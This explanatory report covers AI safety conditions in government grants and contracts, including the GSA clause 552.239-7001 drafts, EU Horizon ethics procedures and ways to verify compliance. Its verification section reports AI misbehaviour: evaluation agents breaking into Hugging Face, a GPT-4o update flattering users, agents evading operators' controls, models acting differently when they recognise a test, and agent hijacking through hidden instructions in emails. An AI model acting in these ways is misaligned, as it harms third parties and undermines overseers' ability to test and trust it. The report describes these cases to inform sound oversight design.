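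The ban applied only to future recipients. It also left HUD with a drafting problem, because the notice didn't define either technology. The same notice lets authorities buy licence plate readers, which are arguably a form of automated surveillance. By contrast, an official can check most of the list's ban on security equipment made by Huawei or ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, by reading the invoice.

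The new restriction also covers what a housing authority buys with the grant, and no separate rule governs how it uses the cameras afterwards. An authority could therefore buy ordinary cameras with the grant and pay for face-matching software from another budget. HUD could have closed this gap with an award term barring recipients from running facial recognition on footage from grant-funded cameras.

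Other HUD money could still pay for facial recognition, according to HUD's *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024). HUD had no list of the housing authorities that used the technology, and the authorities didn't share their surveillance records with HUD. When HUD finds that an authority has misused grant money, it can give the authority between 30 and 120 days to correct the problem before imposing sanctions. But HUD would probably have to learn of the misuse from someone else, as it did from the Post.

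HUD later relied on advice about surveillance. Monocchio (2023), a senior HUD official, wrote to housing authorities in September 2023 about "verified instances" of excessive monitoring and punitive action. He said that surveillance should only identify threats to residents' safety, but he didn't make this a condition of the grants. GAO later interviewed officials at ten authorities, all of whom wanted more direction on facial recognition. According to GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), HUD had no plans to provide it, because it wanted to preserve the authorities' autonomy and thought it would first have to survey about 3,300 of them. GAO thought HUD could write the guidance without a survey and recommended that it do so.

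### Why White House AI rules leave grants out

OMB wrote its AI safety rules for the government's own systems. In March 2024, its memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to manage the risks of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Bateyko and Levy found that the memo expressly exempted grants from the mandatory practices, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include grants.

OMB's legal authority partly explains why its AI memo did not cover grants. In its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB relied mainly on two statutes about the government's use of AI and wrote that the memo "regulates agencies' own use of AI". But OMB has separate authority over grant guidance, so it could have written a companion rule for grants. The Biden administration applied biosecurity controls to grant funding that same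 year.

OMB suggested that grantmakers could follow the AI practices voluntarily, but few seem to have. Bateyko and Levy reviewed 22 agencies' plans for complying with the memo and found only two brief mentions of grants or other financial assistance. They found one later example of voluntary compliance, in January 2025, when the National Institute of Justice asked applicants who wanted to study AI in criminal justice to identify the safety and rights risks of the AI in their research.

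*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 and has much the same scope. It covers AI developed, used or acquired by agencies or on their behalf. It excludes AI used in basic and applied research, unless the research is meant to produce a particular application for an agency. An agency that used a grantee's tool would have to follow the memo, but a university that built the tool for hospitals would not.

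The exemption still appears to be in effect. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo on language models that agencies acquire, treats M-25-21 as current. The White House still listed M-25-21 in July 2026.

In May 2026, OMB proposed a rewrite of the grant regulations that would add conditions on subjects other than AI safety. According to Harvard EELP's *OMB Proposed Rule to Ensure Federal Financial Awards Align with Administration Priorities* (2026), recipients would have to commit to the administration's "Gold Standard Science" policies, and awards could not support diversity, equity and inclusion policies. OMB is evidently willing to set conditions for grants across the government, so the lack of an AI safety condition is a policy choice as well as a legal question.

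### The stricter model in biology

Life-science funding has much more developed safety conditions than AI funding. An institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant DNA must follow NIH's biosafety guidelines for all such work, including projects that other funders pay for. It must also have a biosafety committee to review the research. An AI equivalent would require a university with one federal AI grant to submit all its high-risk AI projects to a safety committee.

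A federal policy issued in May 2024 added checks for research that could make pathogens more dangerous or that others could misuse. The lead scientist assesses the project, the institution reviews that assessment, and the funding agency must approve a plan to reduce the risks before the work goes ahead. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

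Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily and making it harder to detect. The order told agencies to end funding for this work in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and to suspend other federally funded projects of this kind until a new policy was ready.

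The order also sets terms for every federal life-science research grant and contract. Recipients must certify that they don't run, take part in or fund dangerous gain-of-function research, or certain other risky research abroad, in violation of the order and its policies. They must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to bring a fraud claim over a false certification.

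Under the order, an agency may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's own, revoke current funding immediately, and bar the institution from federal life-science grants for up to five years. A five-year ban could cost a large medical school far more than the original project was worth. Institutions therefore have a strong reason to police their staff, but they may also stop harmless research that comes close to the definition.

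Agencies began carrying out the order before they had the full rules. In 2025 NIH asked institutions to search their funded work for projects that might fall under the definition, and it suspended some of them. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and 90 days to revise a separate framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The office missed both deadlines. Until the new versions exist, an institution that certifies compliance with them can't know exactly what it is promising, and a penalty based on the missing details would be open to the clear-notice objection.

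An AI funder could copy the institutional review and the certification fairly easily, but the definition would be harder. Biologists can often say before an experiment that it is meant to make a virus spread more easily, though they argue about borderline cases. AI developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. An AI condition would therefore need both a review at the start and a checkpoint during the project, such as a pause for testing before the team releases the model.

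### A European grant from application to court

The European Union builds ethics checks into its research grants and has a set procedure for breaches. For example, a university and a hospital might apply to Horizon Europe, the EU's 2021 to 2027 research programme, for money to build a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

The application form asks whether the project will develop or use AI. The partners must then describe the ethical risks, such as biased rankings or too little human control, and explain how they will deal with them. Scientific evaluators separately consider whether the proposed system is technically robust. Ethics experts screen the proposals that are in line for funding and send those with serious or complex issues for a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a project, refuse it, or clear it on conditions.

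For the emergency-room model, they might require an independent ethics adviser, or approval from the hospital's ethics committee before the team uses patient records. These requirements become part of the grant agreement, often as documents that the team must deliver by a certain month. The funder can then cite a specific obligation and check on a set date whether the team has met it.

While the project runs, the funding body, usually an agency of the European Commission, can review the work, order an ethics check and audit the accounts. It can normally start a review or audit up to two years after the final payment. If it finds that the team used patient records without approval, it can reduce the grant for a serious breach. The standard agreement counts breaches of ethics rules as serious, and the reduction must be proportionate to the breach's seriousness. Before recovering money, the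 funding body must state the amount and its reasons and give the recipient 30 days to respond. It can also suspend or end the grant, and Horizon Europe's governing regulation requires it to end a project that proves ethically unacceptable.

If the university still disagrees, the dispute goes to the EU's General Court under the standard agreement, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The case is normally a contract claim, in which the judges decide what the agreement required and how much money is due. If the Commission has issued a formal decision ordering repayment, the university can instead ask the court to annul it, and usually has two months to do so.

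Outsiders can struggle to see how well the ethics checks work. The EU's previous research programme funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tested an AI lie detector for travellers at the EU's borders. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's ethics and legal documents. In 2021 the General Court held that the funding agency had to reconsider its refusal to release some of the material, but let it withhold much of the rest to protect commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

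Grant conditions matter in Europe even though the EU has a general AI law. The AI Act exempts systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. A research system can therefore be exempt from the Act while its developers still have to meet the ethics requirements in their grant.

### British funders

British funders leave more of this work to universities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, asks all applicants, not only those working on AI, to identify the ethical issues in their research and explain how they will handle them. Its engineering council also expects researchers to consider the possible effects of their work and adjust it as they learn more. The university must obtain any required ethical approvals, and UKRI can withhold or end funding if the university breaks the grant terms.

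Funders can adapt this approach to many kinds of AI project, but UKRI's standard terms don't include tests that a model must pass. The most specific AI rules from British funders concern the application process. In a 2023 joint statement, major funders including UKRI and the Wellcome Trust told applicants to acknowledge any use of generative AI and told reviewers not to enter confidential applications into such tools.

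## Safety conditions in government contracts

When a government buys an AI system for its own use, it can usually specify how the system must behave in more detail than it could in a grant. One of the most detailed American attempts to do this is clause 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted three times in 2026. Most of the clause protects government data, and little of it covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. But the three drafts show how officials and contractors bargain over the terms of an AI contract, and how a few words can determine whether the government could prove a breach.

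### The White House rules behind the clause

GSA was carrying out two White House policies. The first, the April 2025 memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22), advises agencies on data and vendor dependence and tells them to prefer American AI.

The second is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, from July 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, only if it follows two "unbiased AI principles". The model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

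If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within "a reasonable period to cure", the order also allows the agency to end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of decommissioning the model (taking it out of service).

In a December 2025 memo, OMB explained how to apply the order and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must at least ask vendors for their acceptable use policy, technical documentation such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. A model card may include safety test results, but OMB didn't require any particular test.

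### Three versions in seven months

GSA released the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, five days before OMB's deadline. It planned to add the clause to its schedule of pre-negotiated contracts. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined the schedule in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

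Contractors objected to the draft, and GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026)). GSA published a second draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)).

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On 28 September it issued the third version of the policy as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its normal regulations for a class of contracts. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, had to use it in new solicitations from 19 October. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments, so the text could change again.

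The clause doesn't automatically bind a company that already has a contract. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows contracting officers to add such changes to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means the contractor must get something in return.

GSA changes schedule contracts through a mass modification, a single amendment that it sends to every company on the schedule. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), written while the clause was still a draft, warned that companies would have 60 days to accept and that GSA could decline to extend the contracts of those that refused. Each company formally consents, but one that depends on schedule sales has little real choice. GSA now plans to add the clause to the schedule in an update called Refresh 34, according to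 Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### Which purchases the clause covers

The March draft applied to all contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", so it would have covered facial recognition as well as chatbots. The June draft covered only contracts in which an LLM would process government data. It made exceptions for an LLM inside "a common commercial product", such as a word processor, and for LLM functions that were "incidental" to the purchase.

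Contractors still thought this was too broad. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contracting officers would include the clause as a precaution, and that it could apply when a contractor's employee used a chatbot to help draft a report. The group, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, wanted GSA to count only data submitted directly to the model and to exclude contractors' internal tools.

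GSA largely accepted both requests. The September clause applies only if the LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data is "submitted directly to or produced by the LLM", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause excludes internal tools that the government doesn't receive or use. The Coalition also wanted an exemption for office software with AI features, but GSA instead expressly extended the clause to AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

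The narrower scope makes it easier to tell who has to comply, but it also gives vendors a new defence. The clause "self-deletes" if the LLM is "incidental or ancillary" to the purchase, so a vendor accused of a breach could argue that the clause never applied. The chatbot that GSA received, without asking for it, with its building-maintenance software would probably count as incidental, in which case the clause would not protect the data employees typed into it. A contracting officer can prevent this by stating in the contract that the clause applies.

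### When the model refuses

GSA's March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA published the draft during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions. The draft would have extended an any-lawful-use term well beyond the military.

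The rule could have turned a safety measure into a breach of contract. A government laboratory might ask a model about a dangerous virus as part of lawful defensive research. The developer's classifier might block such questions from everyone because it can't tell defensive research from an attempt to make a weapon. If the classifier reflected the developer's own policy rather than a legal requirement, the vendor would have broken the clause.

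However, vendors didn't have to retrain a model or change its weights. A refusal learned in training was therefore safer for the vendor than one from a separate filter, even if the user saw the same message. Another paragraph required vendors to report changes that weakened "safety guardrails", so a vendor that removed a filter to comply with the licence might also have had to report the removal.

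The March draft listed the terms that the parties to an individual order could negotiate. The list included the licence, along with its rule on refusals, but not the unbiased AI duties.

GSA narrowed the licence in June. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the change. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions only "a license to use the LLM" in the September version, and neither it nor FedScoop mentions a ban on refusals. GSA may have dropped the ban, but these summaries don't establish that. A vendor that relies on filters should check the clause itself before signing.

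### From "unbiased AI" to "reasonable efforts"

The March draft of the General Services Administration's (GSA) proposed clause would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the unbiased AI principles. The June draft was stricter because it dropped those words, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). It would require contractors to ensure that the model is truthful and neutral, and bar them from introducing partisan bias through training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) or other settings.

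The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other advocacy groups criticised these requirements in a joint letter, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents enterprise software companies, also asked for changes.

The September clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted by FedScoop, welcomed the change and called the old requirement unworkable, both technically and as a contract term.

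The clause no longer lists the unbiased AI principles, but GSA couldn't remove them altogether because the executive order still binds the agency. Vendors must provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and that people would disagree about what counts as ideological.

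The "reasonable efforts" standard would make a dispute harder for the government to win. Suppose an agency uses a model to answer questions about disability benefits, and the model gets 60 of 500 answers wrong in a test. Under the June draft, the agency could have argued that the wrong answers were themselves a breach, because the contractor had to ensure that the model was truthful. Under the September clause, the agency has to show that the contractor did less than a reasonable contractor would have done.

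To show that a vendor did not make reasonable efforts, the agency would need records of how the vendor trained and tested the model, and probably an expert on normal industry practice. The vendor could reply that all language models make mistakes and that it ran the usual tests. A vendor that only resells another company's model had no part in training it, so its reasonable efforts might consist of choosing a reputable supplier and writing sensible instructions for the model.

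If the agency ended the contract over the errors, the government would normally have to prove that the vendor was in default, so the vague wording helps the vendor in court. Before a case gets that far, the wording may help the agency, because a vendor that can't be sure it has complied and wants its contract renewed has a reason to give the agency what it asks for. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, warned in FedScoop that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the new duty broadly.

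The drafting is also ambiguous. After listing what the contractor must use reasonable efforts to do, the sentence continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. The agency could argue that the second "must" creates an absolute duty, while the contractor could argue that "reasonable efforts" applies to the whole sentence.

An agency can avoid most of this by adding a measurable duty to its order. For instance, the order might require the vendor to show that each new version answers at least 95 per cent of the agency's benefits questions correctly before anyone uses it, and give the vendor 30 days to fix a version that fails. The agency could then prove a breach from the test results, without arguing about what other companies do.

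### Reporting incidents and changes

All three versions require contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours. The March draft used the broad definition of an incident in federal information-security law. The June version covered any incident that affected a company handling government data, even if the data itself was safe. The September clause covers only incidents that affect the LLM used for the contract and "may affect the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of Government Data". Contractors can sometimes meet the reporting requirement with reports they already file under other federal cybersecurity rules. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had used public feedback to reduce duplicate work.

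The narrower definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out many events that concern AI safety researchers. If an AI agent deletes an agency's files, the contractor has to report it, because the agent has damaged government data. But the contractor may not have to report that a model gave an employee usable instructions for making malware, or that the developer discovered in its own laboratory that the model tries to evade human control.

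The September clause also requires several other notices, with deadlines that Legal 500 and FedScoop describe:

| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 days beforehand |
| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
| Material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the model less truthful | Within 7 days |
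| Material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning about it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates until resolved |

The seven-day notice comes closest to a safety condition on the model itself. The March draft required the contractor to describe the change, explain how it had evaluated the change, and identify any new limitations. The September duty covers a "material change that materially increases" bias or weakens guardrails, so a contractor can dispute whether the change was material and whether its effect was material. The contractor also doesn't need permission to make the change. A reseller might not know that the developer had weakened a guardrail.

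The 30-day notice is more useful for safety because the agency can test a new model before relying on it. Under the March draft, contractors also had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. Under the September clause, if another company retires the model, the contractor must use its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

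Agencies will also have some evidence of what an AI agent did. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works through intermediate steps must make a summary of its recorded steps available to the government. An investigator could use the summary to see which files an agent opened before it deleted them. The contractor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

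Some data protections could make misuse harder to detect. The March draft had an "eyes off" rule, which let a vendor's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Developers often have staff read suspicious conversations to check for misuse. Under the rule, staff might have needed evidence of an incident before reading them.

### Duties for the companies behind the contractor

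Agencies often buy AI from a company that built its product on someone else's model. A flow-down term makes the contractor pass its duties to the companies it relies on. The March draft didn't require a flow-down term, but it made the contractor responsible if a company that supplied, ran or licensed the AI system broke the clause, even one that wasn't a subcontractor.

In June GSA divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote a separate clause for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would apply to companies with no government contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that most contractors only use or integrate models and can't force a large AI developer to change its standard terms. It asked GSA not to hold a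 contractor liable when a developer refuses to cooperate.

PSC thought the duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so a developer might not know that a government contractor was using its model. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed a simpler rule, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA adopted Nvidia's approach. The September clause requires contractors to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors also don't have to pass on the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Models with only published weights aren't exempt. The contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause even if it doesn't control the model, but it can use suppliers' signed statements and existing audits to show that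 it vetted those suppliers.

Assigning duties according to who handles the data makes sense for data protection but works poorly for safety. Suppose an agency uses a model that runs on a cloud company's servers, and the developer never sees the agency's data. The contractor has to pass the data duties to the cloud company but not to the developer, even though the developer knows how it trained the model and is best placed to test for a dangerous capability or remove it. A safety condition would have to apply to the developer directly, or require the contractor to use only models whose developers agree to specified tests.

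GSA also dropped a proposed ban on foreign AI in June. The March draft had banned AI components that foreign companies made or controlled, which Mondaq describes as a major reason for industry's criticism. According to MeriTalk, contractors must now "maximize" their use of American systems and disclose whether anyone has modified the LLM to meet a foreign government's requirements. The disclosure requirement is fairly easy to enforce if the facts come out, but it would be much harder to prove that a contractor could have used more American AI.

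### Testing, suspension and termination

The government can run its own automated tests of the model, including for safety. Under the March draft it could do so at any time and keep its questions and methods secret. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a developers' group, asked GSA to disclose the benchmarks and set a fixed period for correcting failures, because it feared arbitrary terminations.

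Keeping the questions secret prevents a vendor from tuning its model to pass them. But the clause doesn't set a pass mark, so a bad result wouldn't by itself show a breach. An agency could address part of the developers' objection by announcing the subjects and the pass mark in advance and keeping only the questions secret.

An agency can stop using the model after a worrying result without first proving a breach. The first two drafts let it suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the September clause allows suspension "at any time". This power is probably the clause's strongest safety provision, because an official can act on a suspicion. It is also open to abuse, since the vendor can no longer argue that a suspension should end because the problem has been solved.

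The March draft gave vendors no cure period before termination. If the agency ended a contract because the vendor had broken the unbiased AI principles, the vendor would have owed "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no upper limit. The penalty followed the executive order's priorities rather than the seriousness of the harm, so a vendor that had leaked government data would not have owed those costs under the same paragraph.

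In June GSA added written notice, a chance to cure the breach and a cap on decommissioning costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The September clause still has a cap, set at 25 per cent of the affected task or delivery order, FedScoop reported. On a $2 million order, the vendor would owe at most $500,000. That sum would be minor for a large AI developer but could put a small reseller out of business.

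It is less clear whether the right to notice and a cure period survived, because FedScoop's and Legal 500's accounts of the September clause don't mention it. A vendor would still have some basis for demanding time to fix a breach, because the executive order makes vendors pay decommissioning costs only after a reasonable cure period. Mondaq also reports that the clause supplements the government's standard commercial terms rather than replacing them, so the usual termination procedures should apply.

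Contractors did better on intellectual property. The June draft let them keep their existing proprietary data "in its original form". GSA deleted that phrase in September, so they should also be able to keep data they modify while doing the work. The government still owns the data it puts into the model, the model's outputs, and custom features a contractor develops for the government.

### California's vendor checks

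California's Executive Order N-5-26, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2026, focuses on the company selling the AI. It directed state officials to recommend new certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and civil rights violations, including unlawful surveillance. The order also directed officials to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk.

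A certification can be easier to enforce than a promise of reasonable efforts. If a vendor falsely certifies that it screens images for illegal content, the state can point to the false statement. But a vendor could truthfully certify that it has a policy even if the policy works badly, so the state could ask vendors to certify test results and keep the records behind them.

GSA has less freedom to use this method because its own regulation bars it from requiring a certification from a contractor unless a federal procurement statute allows it. According to the Coalition, the June draft would have made contractors certify whether anyone had configured the LLM to comply with foreign laws or policies, but MeriTalk describes the September duty as a disclosure.

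N-5-26 doesn't focus on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. California addresses those in a separate 2025 law, SB 53, which applies to large developers whether or not they sell to the state.

### Leases for AI data centres

The federal government briefly planned to use land to obtain safety commitments. President Biden's January 2025 order on data-centre sites (Executive Order 14141) covered physical security, supply-chain security and cybersecurity, and called for evaluations of the national security risks of models developed at the sites.

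A lease on government land could give the government more leverage than a software contract, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a data centre can't move the building. If the government could end the lease when the company failed to carry out the evaluations, the company would have a strong reason to do them. However, the government would have this leverage only after construction, and before signing, the company could choose private land instead.

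President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which still made federal land available for data centres but dropped the model evaluations. A later president can remove a condition from future leases this way, but revoking an order doesn't by itself cancel a term in a lease that a company has already signed. The commitments would therefore have lasted longer if they had been in signed leases.

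### Voluntary reviews and promises

Two other federal measures from 2026 resemble safety conditions but don't depend on government money. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, provides for a voluntary government review of AI models. The order doesn't make participation a condition of an award, so a developer that declines the review doesn't breach one.

The second measure is the White House accord of 29 September, signed by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor could provide the checking that many contract terms lack. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal penalty, and that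 Trump described it as "morally binding".

Some of the companies that signed the accord also have government contracts, but those contracts don't automatically include the accord's promises. If one of these companies dismissed its auditor, a contracting officer couldn't withhold payment for that reason alone. An agency could change this by copying the commitment into its next contract, or by requiring the developer to complete the voluntary review before the agency uses a new model. The developer would then have a contractual duty to the agency, which could refuse to pay for a model that hadn't been through the review.

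## Checking whether a developer has complied

An agency that wants to withhold payment or end an award has to show what the developer did wrong. The agency should therefore state in the award what evidence the developer must provide and who may inspect its work, because a developer that never agreed to an inspection can usually refuse one.

### The evidence an agency can ask for

The weakest evidence is self-certification, in which the developer signs a statement that it has met the condition. The company building the software-writing model in the earlier example would certify that it had run the hacking tests before each release. This takes little effort, and the company may be more careful because it could be liable for a false statement. But the certificate doesn't show whether the tests were any good. The government has had this problem with ordinary software. A January 2025 executive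 order states that some suppliers promise to follow cybersecurity practices but leave well-known flaws unfixed (Federal Register, 2025).

Documents such as test reports and logs let the agency check the developer's claims, if it has someone who can understand them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines how the developer tested its model and whether the results support its conclusions. Such an assessment can expose a miscalculation or an exaggerated claim, but not a bad result that the developer left out of the documents.

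Full logs are more useful than summaries, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Someone who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

Incident reports show how a system behaves in practice, which a test may not predict. But an absence of reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking for problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. A 72-hour reporting period that starts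 at discovery, like the one in GSA's contract clause, would not have begun until a week after the attack ended.

In October, three federal agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. The practices cover incidents during training and evaluation and include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are voluntary, but an agency could require them in an award. The requirement would cover many laboratory incidents that GSA's clause leaves out because they don't affect government data.

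Government testing lets officials examine a model without relying on the developer's account. They choose the questions and see the answers, although they may see only the version the developer gives them. They also learn little about the company's internal practices, such as whether it protects the model's weights from theft.

An independent auditor can examine those practices by interviewing staff and reading internal records, and can repeat the developer's tests with different methods. The main weakness of these audits is that the developer usually chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that participating companies pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would then assign accredited auditors. Auditors would have less reason to please a company if it couldn't choose who replaced them.

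Evaluators placed inside the company can see the most. They can watch a model develop, ask why the company dropped a test, and notice a problem before release. The Pentagon already stations inspectors at some weapons factories. But evaluators inside a company depend on its cooperation, and after months beside its staff they may become reluctant to criticise them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A funding award could prevent this by guaranteeing access and requiring the agency's consent before the company removes an evaluator.

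| Evidence | Access needed | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | None | Developer |
| Documents | Test records and logs | Developer to prepare them, agency to review them |
| Incident reports | The developer's account, and its logs if the account is disputed | Developer |
| Government testing | The model, ideally with and without its safety filters | Government |
| Independent audit | Staff, internal records and often the model | Developer |
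| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access to staff, records and unreleased models | Whoever the agreement names |

A contractor can include its share of these costs in its price, so the agency may end up paying for them anyway.

### Why AI conditions are hard to verify

A developer can change an AI model without changing its name, so earlier test results may not apply to the version in use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but the company admitted that none of them specifically tracked flattery. Tests of the old version would not have revealed the problem either. A funding award therefore has to tie each test result to an exact version and specify which changes require another test.

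Scores also depend heavily on how the testers run the test. In January 2025 the US government's AI testing centre published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of whether hidden instructions in material such as emails could make an AI agent do something harmful. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new attack, which testers had designed for that model, worked 81 per cent of the time. In another part of the study, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. A developer could therefore have reported the 11 per cent figure honestly and still given the agency a poor idea of the risk.

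Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found that models can often tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. That result covers only recognition, but Schoen and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were more aware of being evaluated. Tests may therefore understate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Agencies can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work and comparing the results with logs from real use.

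Finally, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) go out of date. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reported that the best systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in one software benchmark in 2023 and 71.7 per cent a year later. A test that was difficult at the start of a three-year grant may be trivial by the end. Published questions can also get into training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on similar new questions (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale has a commercial interest in this claim because it builds and sells alternative tests, but the problem is well known.

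*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) and ExecutiveGov report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that grades models on data it keeps secret. But the secrecy makes it harder for a developer to dispute a failed test, because the developer can't examine the questions its model supposedly got wrong.

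### Testing a 1 per cent limit

Suppose the award for the software-writing model requires that no more than 1 per cent of its responses be harmful on a defined hacking test. The agency runs trials and wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit.

If exactly 1 per cent of responses were harmful, the chance of *n* harmless responses in a row would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. So if the agency sees no failures in about 300 independent trials, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

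With one failure, the agency has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, which gives 0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n*−1). This falls below 5 per cent at 473 trials, so the agency needs about 475. With two failures, it needs about 630.

The trials have to be independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, because a model that always refuses those 30 might still answer a different one.

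The agency also has to decide what to do about an unclear result. In a test of 300 trials, no failures would show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and seven or more would show, with similar confidence, that it is above 1 per cent. One to six failures would leave the question open. Such a result counts against the developer if the award requires it to prove that it complies, and in the developer's favour if the agency has to prove a breach.

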